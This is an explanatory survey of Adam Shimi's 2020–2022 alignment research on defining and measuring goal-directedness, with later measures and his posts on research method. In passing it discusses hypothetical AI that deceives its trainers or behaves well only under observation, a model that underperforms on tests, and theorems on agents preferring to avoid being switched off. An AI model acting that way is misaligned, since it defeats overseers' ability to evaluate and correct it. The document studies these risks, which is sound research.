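# Adam Shimi on goal-directedness and the methods of alignment research, 2020–2022

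## What it means to pursue a goal: the question and the 2021 literature review

Adam Shimi is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Between 2020 and 2022, first independently and then at the London company Conjecture, Shimi worked on two questions: what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and how a field can study a danger that has not yet arrived. Michele Campolo, Joe Collman and Sabrina Tang worked with Shimi on the first. *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, a series of rough early posts by Shimi, Collman and colleagues, gave the group two aims: to formalize the intuitions behind goal-directedness, and to find out how much it matters for AI safety.

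Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal. It may come in degrees, and it has no agreed definition, which is a problem for alignment research because the disasters it studies typically involve a powerful system with the wrong goal. In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, Shimi (2020) described the work of clarifying the idea as "deconfusion", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Deconfusion means making a vague but important idea clear enough to reason with, often by formalizing it. Nate Soares, then the institute's director, wanted people to be able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The result could be a formula or a list of examples whose degree of goal-directedness everyone accepts. Shimi expected almost every line of alignment research to benefit. For instance, someone overseeing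 the training of an AI system would know what to look for when checking whether it has started to make long-term plans of its own.

### Shah's argument

The question came out of four posts in which the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked whether advanced AI has to pursue goals at all. Many people thought that coherence arguments, which show how inconsistent preferences can be exploited, had settled this. For example, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap, can end up three cents poorer with the fruit they started with. Theorems of this kind, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximizes the expected value of a utility function, which gives each state or history of the world a number for how desirable it is. A superintelligent system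 would presumably have no inconsistencies that humans could exploit, so it would look to us like a utility maximizer, and utility maximizers seem dangerous.

Shah objects that any system can be described as a utility maximizer. For any system, one can write a utility function that assigns 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to all others, and the system maximizes it perfectly. Shah also gives a stepwise version, which assigns 1 to each action that the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) prescribes after the history so far, and 0 to any other action. A robot that only twitches maximizes such a function, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither pursues a goal in any ordinary sense, and no trader can exploit either of them. Describing a system as a utility maximizer therefore doesn't rule out any behavior, and the coherence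 arguments alone cannot show that advanced AI must have goals.

Shah still thought it likely that people would build goal-directed systems, because such systems are useful, but people could choose to build something else. If dangerous AI needs goals, less goal-directed designs might be safer. Existing candidates included agents that pursue only what their supervisor wants in the short term, and Eric Drexler's proposal to get advanced AI from a large collection of narrow services. Nobody can judge whether such designs are safer, or whether they could compete, without knowing what goal-directedness is.

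Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, accepted Shah's core argument but thought he had misread the original claim, which was that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. Kosoy also doubted that humanity can do without goal-directed AI, since defending against hostile systems requires long-term plans in the physical world. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that the coherence arguments still give reason to expect pressure towards goals, even if they prove nothing about where a given system ends up. A much later commenter on Shah's post objected that training rewards outcomes and would therefore remove any odd preference for going round in circles. That seems right about a lot of current training, but it is an extra premise about how people train AI, and Shah's point was that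 the argument needs an extra premise.

### Five tests for a definition

Campolo, Collman and Shimi published their literature review in January 2021. They read alignment research alongside philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, collected what people seem to believe about goal-directedness, and turned those beliefs into tests for any proposed definition. They took from Kosoy the idea that intuitions are to philosophy roughly what experimental data are to science, so a definition should agree with them in the simple cases unless there is a good reason not to. They did not hold all of these intuitions themselves, and Shimi later asked Shah to make that clear in a summary of the review.

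The first test, a direct response to Shah, is that the space of goals must be smaller than the set of all utility functions. It should include "human well-being" but exclude "pick actions that start with the letter A". One way to narrow the space is to require that goals be simple, because a utility function that encodes a system's entire behaviour is about as complicated as a mechanical description of the system. Another is to drop utility functions. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, proposed defining an agent's goals in terms of the agent's own concepts. The authors were interested, but nobody knew how to find such concepts inside a trained network, or even how to define "concept".

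The next test for a definition of goal-directedness is explainability. The definition should supply explanations in terms of goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the better these should compare with mechanical explanations in accuracy and effort. People talk about goals because it helps them predict behavior. Anyone who assumes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, "wants" to win can predict how a game will end, though hardly anyone can predict its next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. He contrasted it with predicting from the laws of physics (the physical stance) and from what the parts are for (the design stance).

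Shah read a draft and was not convinced by this one. He thought it was a reasonable account of what humans mean by goals, but he wanted a definition for understanding AI risk and didn't think this one would help much. The authors replied that human intuitions are most reliable for systems of this kind, so a risk scenario that features them deserves more credence. This is a modest defence, since it only helps in judging how far to trust a scenario, and the authors granted that systems that are hard to explain may also be dangerous.

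The link between goal-directedness and generalization was the least controversial. A system that pursues a goal will adapt when its surroundings change. Psychologists have used this idea for more than fifty years to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit, which is automatic and takes little effort but doesn't adjust when an experimenter changes the rules. Goal-directed behaviour does adjust, but it requires deliberation. Shimi and his co-authors looked for someone who denied the link and found no one.

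The demand for far-sightedness, by contrast, comes almost entirely from alignment researchers. To Dennett or a neuroscientist, a system that looks only one step ahead can be as goal-directed as any other. Alignment researchers ask for long horizons because a system gains nothing by accumulating resources or deceiving its trainers unless later outcomes count toward its goals. The literature review acknowledges that this intuition may not belong to the general idea of goal-directedness, but it keeps the test that more goal-directed systems should have goals with longer timescales.

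The last test is competence, which the review divides into ideal accomplishment and efficiency. Ideal accomplishment is how far a system can get towards its goal, such as whether a chess player can beat a range of opponents. Efficiency is how quickly and directly it gets there. A weak player wants to win just as much as a champion does, so a definition should require only a minimum of ideal accomplishment, enough to reveal the goal. Efficiency should rise with goal-directedness, since an observer can hardly explain a system's behavior by its goal if the system keeps straying from it. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" complicate this. They pick at random among, say, the top few percent of actions instead of taking the best one, in the hope of reaching the goal without the side effects of extreme optimization. If they work, efficiency may have more to do with the danger of goal-directedness than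 with goal-directedness itself.

Optimization and agency are closely related to goal-directedness, but the authors explained why neither could replace it. If optimization means an internal search through options, a thermostat doesn't optimize, yet Dennett counts it as an intentional system. If it means robustly pushing the world towards a small set of target states, as Alex Flint defines it, then a growing tree qualifies and an incompetent goal-seeker may not. Agency comes with even more assumptions. One definition from the study of living systems requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings and follow its own norms, and excludes a system that only optimizes a function fixed from outside. Ngo, however, used "agency" and "goal-directedness" interchangeably. The authors judged goal-directedness the more tractable of the two.

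### Four proposals

The authors then apply the tests to four proposals. Under the first, based on Dennett's intentional stance, a system is goal-directed exactly when ascribing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behavior better than a mechanical account does. The second replaces beliefs and desires with the maximization of expected utility. The other two are Ngo's list of six traits and Kosoy's formula.

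| Proposal | Space of goals | Explainability | Generalization | Far-sightedness | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Weak: no account of what a goal is | Strong, by definition | Good | No requirement | Good |
| Expected-utility version | Utility functions simpler than a mechanical account | As for the stance | As for the stance | As for the stance | As for the stance |
| Ngo's six criteria | The system's own concepts; hard to assess | Good | Good | Explicit requirement | Good |
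| Kosoy's definition | Pairs of a utility function and a prior | Clear only in the limit | Good, once the goal is fixed | No requirement | Strong |

The problem with the intentional stance is that Dennett gives no measure of "better", which could refer to accuracy, the amount of computation needed, or some mix. People's habits can't serve as the measure, because people take up the stance far too readily. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that played a psychotherapist by turning a user's own words into questions, and was startled by how quickly users grew attached to it.

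Ronny Fernandez supplied the expected-utility version in a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez thought Shah's argument was technically sound but beside the point, because the question is whether utility maximization is the *best* explanation of a system. Fernandez argued that Shah's made-up utility functions never give the best explanation, since they have to encode the system's whole behaviour.

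Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already built a small working model of the same idea. They compare describing a system as a "device", which maps inputs to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which pursues a utility function and usually takes the best action for it. A stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabolic path. AlphaGo's policy network is easier to predict as an agent, because its goal can be stated in one sentence, while the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally long.

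To calculate the probability that a system is an agent, Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two kinds of description, compute how probable each kind makes the observed behaviour, and apply Bayes' rule. If the agent descriptions together give a path a probability of 0.003 and the device descriptions give it 0.001, the system is an agent with probability 0.003/0.004, or 75%. They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions assume that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, while the device descriptions assume that it reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The results matched intuition, in that a triangle that ran in circles was classed as a device, one that went straight to a particular spot was classed as an agent, and other paths fell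 in between.

These are toy results, and Orseau and colleagues restricted the goals by hand, giving the triangle only four possible ones. The general theory also has a problem. If descriptions are penalized only for length, a fixed interpreter program can turn any agent description into a device description, so the advantage of the agent view cannot exceed the length of that interpreter. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalizing computing time too, which loosens this limit. A later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), describes their method as the closest to its own, but it measures the extent to which a system can be seen as optimizing a goal, and does so for arbitrary variables in a causal model.

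Ngo's six criteria are self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (judging plans by their outcomes), scale (caring about distant and long-term effects), coherence and flexibility. Each is a matter of degree. The list does well on the tests, but the authors objected that it describes how goal-directedness emerges more than its consequences, and so is less useful than Dennett's account for predicting what a system will do. They also found no other source that makes self-awareness a condition.

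Kosoy's definition, which grew out of a correspondence with Shimi, is the only fully formal one. It counts in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. A goal is a utility function U together with a prior ζ, the probabilities that an agent starts out with about its environment. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some such goal for which every policy π′ that expects at least as much utility as π satisfies:

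K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

Here ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments that short programs can generate, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀. The first two terms on the right are the penalty for the goal, which is larger when the goal is contrived.

If the prior and the utility function together take 100 bits to specify and g is 50, then any policy that does at least as well as π, including π itself, takes at least 150 bits. Shah's trick no longer works, because a utility function that rewards exactly what a 150-bit policy does has to contain that policy. The utility function then takes about 150 bits itself, which leaves g at around zero.

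The definition does so well on efficiency because, with the goal held fixed, a higher g always means more expected utility. Suppose a second policy scores 20 on the same 100-bit goal. Since 20 is less than π's score of 50, some policy of fewer than 150 bits must do at least as well as the second policy. No policy that short can match π, so π must also beat the second policy.

Kosoy first thought the definition could not rely on program length alone, because "the best policy for this goal" is itself a short description of a policy, and so wrote a version that also counts time and memory. Both versions turned out to work. One would hope that a very goal-directed policy has a short explanation, but the formula gives only a lower bound on the policy's length, not an upper one. The explanation is clear when g is infinite, because the policy is then optimal for its goal. In the length-only version,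 though, such a policy is uncomputable, so no real machine could run it.

Of the four, the authors thought two were the most promising: the expected-utility version of the intentional stance and Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence. They warned that Kosoy's formula is so compressed that it needs much more exploration. Others built on the review. In January 2022, a researcher about to start a project under Shimi's supervision wrote down their initial beliefs in *Goal-directedness*, starting from the review's collection of ideas.

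### The dispute over method

Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, had a more basic objection to starting from what people in the literature seem to be saying. He wanted to look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work. "If there is no such definition, great! Those arguments are wrong then." Shah largely agreed. He thought collecting intuitions might be a useful way to search for definitions, but he would choose the definition that makes the AI risk argument work best.

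Shimi shared the aim but doubted the method, because showing that *no* property makes the arguments work looked extremely hard. It seemed easier to formalize the ideas that people already point to and then see whether the arguments worked. If they didn't, that would be strong evidence against them, though not proof. Shimi called this approach a bet. Kokotajlo answered that the best evidence against the existence of such a concept would be a serious but failed attempt to find one.

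Shimi then wrote a separate post against the "backward approach", which works back from the risk arguments to the concept they need. Shimi had tried it on Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ends, such as improving themselves. That argument relies only on the idea that a goal-directed system tries to get better at reaching its goal, and the same was true of each of Omohundro's other cases. Working backward therefore led to the intuition that Shimi was already trying to formalize. Shimi preferred to work forward by proposing a definition, testing it against intuitions, and then testing it against the risk arguments. Kokotajlo worried that the middle step might rule out definitions that suit the risk arguments well. He thought that intuitions should guide the search but shouldn't be enough to reject a definition, and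 Shimi agreed.

Ngo objected to the distinction itself. He argued that the forward approach would miss important ideas if it started from intuitions about humans alone, and would hardly differ from the backward approach if it started from intuitions about superintelligence. He also thought it "bad philosophy" to expect a fundamental definition of agency, when nobody has one for tables or democracy. He preferred to treat the concept as a loose cluster of traits and work out which of them create most of the danger while adding little to a system's abilities. Developers could then try to train systems that lack those traits. Shimi conceded, writing that the distinction had "felt shakier by the day" and that Ngo's comment "finally puts it out of its misery".

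Shimi and Ngo still disagreed about the order of the work. Ngo wanted an account of how goal-directedness arises in training, because there is no artificial general intelligence to observe yet, a deceptive system would behave well under observation, and anyone who builds a dangerous system will need to know what went wrong in its training. Shimi accepted the last reason outright. To the point about deception, Shimi replied that researchers could check a good definition against a system's internal workings as well as its behavior. But Shimi wanted to define goal-directedness first and study training afterwards, while Ngo expected the two to develop together, with each new example correcting a tentative definition. Shimi also still believed that there is a core concept of goal-directedness, close to the human kind, and that it is efficient to find that concept first and fit it to AI later.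 Shimi's model for this approach was the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who formalized knowledge and causation by starting from philosophers' puzzles and then adjusting the result to the problem at hand.

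## The attempt to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone

In a short post of June 2020, before the literature review, Shimi argued that goal-directedness depends only on what a system would do. If two systems would act alike in every situation, they are equally goal-directed, even if one is an enormous lookup table and the other has a little person inside working the controls. This definition is behavioural, whereas a structural one would depend on a system's internal workings, such as whether it searches over plans. The post belonged to the series of rough pieces in which Shimi and colleagues set out their individual ideas, so it didn't commit the rest of the group.

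Shimi still wanted researchers to look inside systems, because nobody can watch a system in every situation and its source code is usually all that is available. But Shimi thought they should first define goal-directedness in terms of behaviour, and then use a system's internals to compute how goal-directed it is. Shimi admitted having made the mistake of searching a program for its goals without knowing what would count as one.

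The argument for defining goal-directedness by behaviour alone was that alignment researchers care about it because it should help them predict whether a system is safe and whether it can compete with other designs, and both depend only on behaviour. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two systems could be equally safe and equally competitive but differ in goal-directedness, and the prediction would fail.

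### Objections from Ngo and Wentworth

Ngo answered with an analogy to anger. Knowing whether people are angry helps predict whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people can differ in how safe they are, for example because one of them is tired and goes to bed instead of starting a fight. Ngo also thought a behavioural definition would leave out much of what anger is, because angry people fantasise about punching someone and calm people can pretend to be angry.

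Shimi replied that if a person would act the same way in every situation, whether angry or pretending, the difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to know whether the person will throw a punch. After rereading the exchange, Shimi conceded that the original argument probably failed, but kept the conclusion that identical behaviour should mean identical goal-directedness.

Ngo thought this case too remote to matter. He doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems with identical behaviour unless both did basically the same thinking. An infinite lookup table could do so in theory, but people will never encounter one, so he thought it shouldn't shape their everyday concepts. He compared Shimi to someone who tells a rocket engineer that "length" needs fixing because an engine and a door handle would be equally long at the speed of light. Ngo's own example was AlphaGo,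 which searches through many possible continuations of a game, while its value network alone plays well without any search. This difference is hard to see from their moves, but knowing about it helps predict what each will do in a new position.

The AlphaGo example shows that Shimi's definition gives little help to someone who has seen only part of a system's behaviour. It doesn't refute the definition, because two programs that differ in some new position don't have identical behaviour. Another commenter made the same point by citing Stuart Armstrong's result that an observer cannot infer what someone values from their behaviour without assuming something about how the values produce it. Shimi came to see the disagreement with Ngo as narrower than it had looked. In Shimi's revised view, both cared about behaviour, but Ngo thought nobody could extract the relevant facts from it without assumptions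 about the system's cognition. Shimi still disagreed, but admitted that the case was "far less settled than I assumed".

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher then working on a theory of abstraction, argued that even if safety depends only on behaviour, and goal-directedness helps to predict safety, it doesn't follow that goal-directedness depends only on behaviour. Goals cause behaviour, and a cause can involve a lot that its effect doesn't show. An infection can cause a cough, for example, but the sound of the cough doesn't fully describe the infection. Wentworth also denied that danger is as closely linked to goals as the argument requires. An AI system could be dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are, by making big irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop. Wentworth thought human goals mattered most, because asking whether an AI system does what people want requires some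 account of what it means to want something.

Shimi accepted all of this except the emphasis on humans, arguing that simpler systems would teach more at first. Wentworth was open to a behavioural definition and objected only to the argument for it. Shimi therefore held the position without a conclusive argument for it, and resolved to "try to do it and see if I fail".

### The formulas of March 2021

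Shimi had already made one attempt in *Focus* (2020), which proposed measuring how close a system's behaviour comes to anything that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce for a given goal. The comparison included the results of limited training, to avoid penalizing incompetence. Shah pointed out that the measure would still penalize ignorance. Someone who wants sweet things might try an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter, and would score lower because a policy trained on every state would have learned to avoid the fruit.

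Collman worried about goals such as "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess", which a system that only ever fetches bananas would seem to pursue perfectly. Collman suggested defining a goal across many environments, including some with no bananas and an easy checkmate on the board, where the system's behaviour would show that it pursues only bananas.

In the formulas of March 2021, a goal g specifies the states that a system should reach in each environment in a large finite set. The system is a program π that receives observations and returns actions. Only goals with K(g) < K(π) count, where K is Kolmogorov complexity, so a goal has to be simpler than the system. As in Kosoy's definition, this limit is meant to block Shah's trick of fitting a goal to whatever the system does. For each goal that meets this condition, Shimi defined four numbers between 0 and 1.

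Complexity is 1 − 1/K(g), so a 10-bit goal scores 0.9 and a 100-bit goal 0.99. Shimi wanted to use it to compare goals that score about equally well on everything else, as a guide to which of them training is more likely to produce.

To measure generalization, Shimi took the share of starting points in each environment from which the system reaches the goal, excluding those from which the goal is unreachable. Shimi then averaged these shares and subtracted a correction for goals that are easy to reach by accident. The correction is 1 divided by the number of steps after which a randomly moving system is probably in a goal state. Suppose a system reaches its goal from 9 of 10 starting points in one maze and 7 of 10 in another, and random movement takes 10 steps in both. The average is 0.8, the correction is 0.1, and generalization is 0.7. A goal that includes every state scores 0, because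 random movement reaches it at once.

Efficiency is the number of steps the best policy would need divided by the number the system takes, averaged over the cases where it reaches the goal. If the shortest path has 4 steps and the system takes 5, efficiency is 0.8.

Explainability is Shimi's version of the intentional stance, and depends on how well the goal predicts what the system does. Shimi would first train another policy on the goal, with a reward of −1 for each state outside the goal and 0 for a goal state. That policy need not be optimal, but it has to do clearly better than chance. Its training yields a value for every action in every state, and the system's deviation at each step is

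(value of the best action − value of the chosen action) / value of the best action

A low average deviation means that the goal predicts the system well. Shimi would then compare the goal's predictions with those of the best simple mechanical model. The difference runs from −1, where the mechanical model predicts far better, to 1, where the goal does.

Shimi didn't combine the numbers into one score, because different questions might need different parts of them. For example, a system might count as having one main goal if that goal generalizes about twice as well as any other. When a commenter asked how the numbers related to safety, Shimi suggested that a system with one dominant goal was more at risk of the problems Shah had connected with goal-directedness. Shimi didn't know what probability should count as "probably in a goal state", or how far above chance the trained policy should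 perform.

### Why the formulas failed

Shimi had called the numbers "sufficient statistics". Strictly, a summary of some data is sufficient for a question if, once you know the summary, you can learn nothing more about the question from the rest of the data. Wentworth pointed out that Shimi had argued that the four factors were relevant, but had never tried to show that nothing else could be.

Wentworth's other criticism was more fundamental, and the explainability term supports it. The values of actions matter only relative to one another, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no preference. If the best action has a value of 10 and the system picks one with a value of 8, the deviation is (10 − 8)/10, or 0.2. Adding 90 to every action's value reduces the deviation to (100 − 98)/100, or 0.02, even though the system's choice and the goal's ranking of the actions are unchanged.

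The formula also fails when the best action's value is negative or zero. With a reward of −1 per step, an action that leads to the goal in four steps is worth −4, and one that leads there in six is worth −6. If the system picks the slower one, its deviation is (−4 + 6)/−4, or −0.5, which is outside the range from 0 to 1. And if the reward depends on the state the system arrives in, a final step into the goal is worth 0, so the formula divides by zero.

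Dividing by the gap between the best and worst actions would fix most of this, but so would other changes, and nothing in Shimi's argument favours one over another. Wentworth made the general point that when several formulas that aren't equivalent look equally plausible, nobody has understood the idea well enough to quantify it, and each formula is only a proxy. Wentworth compared them to counting how often a person presses an approval button as a measure of how good an AI system's actions are. Proxies of this kind fail once anyone optimizes for them, and here adding a large constant would be enough to cause the failure.

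Shimi first defended the formulas as a concrete claim for others to test, then agreed with Wentworth after they talked privately. Shimi later said that the arguments for a definition work like a set of equations, and that if they have many solutions, it is misleading to present one as *the* solution. Shimi went back to looking for arguments that would leave only one solution.

### The restatement of August 2021

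*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* claimed much less and offered no formulas. Shimi now wrote that people who discuss goal-directedness care about a range of possible behaviours, some of them dangerous. Shimi could not say whether a goal-directed system would produce a given behaviour, which makes it harder to understand the risks and to detect such systems. A clearer picture of the range would be useful even to someone who wants a structural definition, because any such definition also constrains how a system behaves.

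Shimi also denied that the earlier post endorsed behaviourism, the view that talk of mental states is unnecessary, since this would clash with the intentional stance, which Shimi favoured. Shimi also rejected the reading that only behaviour helps in checking for goals. Shimi thought that knowing a system's structure was probably the only practical way to find out what it will do, and had come to see the value of asking what a system could justifiably believe given its training. Shimi thought the main way the behavioural approach could be wrong was that the range of behaviours might prove impossible to formalize.

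A commenter asked how defining goal-directedness by behaviour fits with deception, since a goal-directed system could fake almost any behaviour for a while. Shimi answered that the system must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to accomplish its goal. That is a fair defence of the definition, which covers everything a system would ever do, but it does little to help an overseer who has to judge the system before that behaviour appears. Shimi wasn't sure that anyone could detect deception from a system's structure either.

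### Later measures

Others had started from a system's internal workings. Mark Xu, in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), called a system mechanistically goal-directed if its workings divide roughly into a goal and a process that optimizes for it. Xu adapted the literature review's tests to internal mechanisms but dropped far-sightedness, since a far-sighted system might differ from a short-sighted one in a single parameter. Xu's main conjecture was that, given complicated enough goals and varied enough environments, a system that behaves as if it has a goal will also contain one. It remained an open question whether a large collection of rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

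Shimi broadly agreed with the conjectures, at least for systems that are competent and generalize well, but objected to one of Xu's examples. Xu had written that a maze-solver might behave the same way whether it used good rules of thumb or a systematic search. Shimi replied that the two would match only in the mazes someone had tried, and that if they matched in every maze, the internal difference would not matter. This reply keeps the 2020 definition, but it also explains why Ngo and Xu wanted to look inside the system, because people only see how it behaves in the mazes they have tried.

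*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, published by Matt MacDermott and colleagues in December 2024, gave the behavioural approach a sounder formula, "maximum entropy goal-directedness", which also builds on Dennett. For every level of success a system could have at a goal, they take the most random policy that achieves that level. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's choices, and score how much better it predicts them than random guessing. Because the comparison covers every level of success, a system that is bad at its goal can still score as goal-directed.

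MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a 50–50 guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two choices. They prove that multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant leaves the score unchanged, so the measure lacks the flaw that Wentworth found in Shimi's term. When they tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff, the score for reaching the target area fell as they enlarged it. Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it, which is also why Shimi corrected for goals that are easy to reach by accident.

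Shah's trick still works, though, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score when measured against its own actions. Someone therefore has to choose which outcomes could count as goals, and a poor choice can hide a goal altogether. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. The score also depends on the situations in which people observe the system, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them to different places.

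In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism of earlier approaches, among which they cite the 2021 literature review. They argue that these approaches often equate goal-directedness with success at a task, which has more to do with ability. This is a little harsh on the review, which required only a minimum of success, but it is a good criticism of the efficiency factor in Shimi's formulas. A system that takes 5 steps because it cannot find the 4-step path scores 0.8, the same as one that could find it but doesn't try.

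Everitt and colleagues, who include Shah, define goal-directedness as the use a system makes of the abilities it has:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A model scores 0.75 if it builds a tower of 16.5 cm when random stacking would give 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. To estimate full use, the researchers tested models on the parts of a task separately and simulated what those abilities would achieve together. The tasks used three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the measurements had random errors of about 10%. In other tasks, it had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions to its moves and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

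In March and April 2025 they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

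The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the method measures something stable, at least within one world of blocks. Companies have long since replaced the models tested. The method also assumes that models do their best on the separate parts of a task. A model that held back on both the parts and the whole task would look less able than it is, and could score as fully goal-directed. The method measures effort towards the goal in the prompt, so it cannot detect a goal of the model's own, which is the kind that worries alignment researchers most.

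Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and an observer has to choose one of these descriptions before measuring anything. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculations soon become intractable. Examining a system's internals doesn't solve the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may look for something yellow without representing cheese. In their view, a measurement describes how well a model of agency fits a system, and researchers would do better to observe how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

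Rajcic and Søgaard back this up with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, since sorting points into two groups is hardly the pursuit of a goal, and another method might have succeeded. The conceptual argument is stronger. If it is right, there may be no unique formula of the kind Shimi looked for after the exchange with Wentworth. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

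The most detailed attempt to combine the two approaches is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on grids it could see in full. 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) and 79% on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, perhaps because picking up keys usually helps in the games described in its training data.

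They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified around 70% of squares correctly, and recovered the rough positions of the model and the goal but few details of the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the reconstructed one. Many apparent mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves given the model's imprecise representation of the grid, which is hard to tell from the moves alone. In principle Shimi's definition can allow for this, since a complete record of what the model would do on every possible grid should also reveal that imprecision. But nobody has such a record, and the probe needed only a sample of runs.

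It is less clear whether that internal picture guides the moves. The moves did not change when Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probe had read it. They changed only when the researchers intervened in every layer at once, and at other points in the text. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them.

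## How to study a problem before it appears: the posts on method, 2021–2022

After the formulas failed, Shimi took up the more general question of how alignment researchers can know anything about their subject. In *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, Shimi (2021) asked readers to imagine having to cure a disease that nobody has caught yet, with no patients to examine and no way to check whether a drug works. Alignment seemed even harder, because the technology that would cause the problem didn't exist either.

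Shimi calls a way of producing knowledge an epistemic strategy. The main one in science is to build a model, derive a prediction and check it against the world. The check can be very indirect, as when astronomers infer black holes from the light of matter falling in, but the black holes already exist. Engineers who don't yet understand a problem try their best solution, see how it fails, and try again. In 2021 nobody had a human-level AI system on which to use either strategy. Researchers could experiment on weaker systems or toy problems, but then they had to argue that the results would apply to human-level AI, and with a dangerous enough system there might be only one chance to get it right.

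Shimi argued that the usual methods lose their guarantees in alignment, so researchers should borrow from any field they can and explain how each method is supposed to produce knowledge. This did not mean that experiments are useless, and Shimi rewrote a draft that gave that impression. Shimi thought that much of the field's confusion came from researchers not giving these explanations. Some machine learning researchers assumed that any sound experiment on AI must help with alignment. Critics dismissed conceptual work (work on what the problem is and what a solution would look like) because it was informal, or dismissed experiments just because they used current models. Newcomers learned the vocabulary but couldn't contribute.

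### Alignment arguments as theoretical computer science

Shimi, whose doctorate was in the theory of distributed computing, took examples from theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can compute and how many steps it takes. The most developed example concerns Omohundro's argument about intermediate ends, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated as a claim that ends such as staying in operation are useful for most final goals. Nobody knows what goals future systems will have, so it isn't obvious what anyone can learn from a claim about "most goals".

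Alex Turner and colleagues had turned the claim into theorems. Suppose an agent can go left, to a switch that turns it off, or right, to a room with three doors that lead to different outcomes. A goal assigns values to the four outcomes, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, and there are 24 ways to distribute these values. Being switched off gets the 10 in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the best policy is to go right and stay on. The theorems extend this counting to environments with certain symmetries, where for every goal, most of the versions made by swapping values between states favour such behaviour. They don't show that every goal favours it, or that people pick goals at random.

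Shimi compared this to smoothed analysis. Complexity theorists usually judge an algorithm by its slowest input, because they rarely know which inputs people will use. The simplex algorithm, a common tool for optimizing under linear constraints, looks impractical by this measure because some inputs take exponentially many steps, but it is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by adding a little random noise to each input and averaging the running time. The slow inputs are so isolated that the noise nearly always turns them into fast ones. Shimi suggested that goals without dangerous subgoals are also rare and hard to find, though in this case people want to find them.

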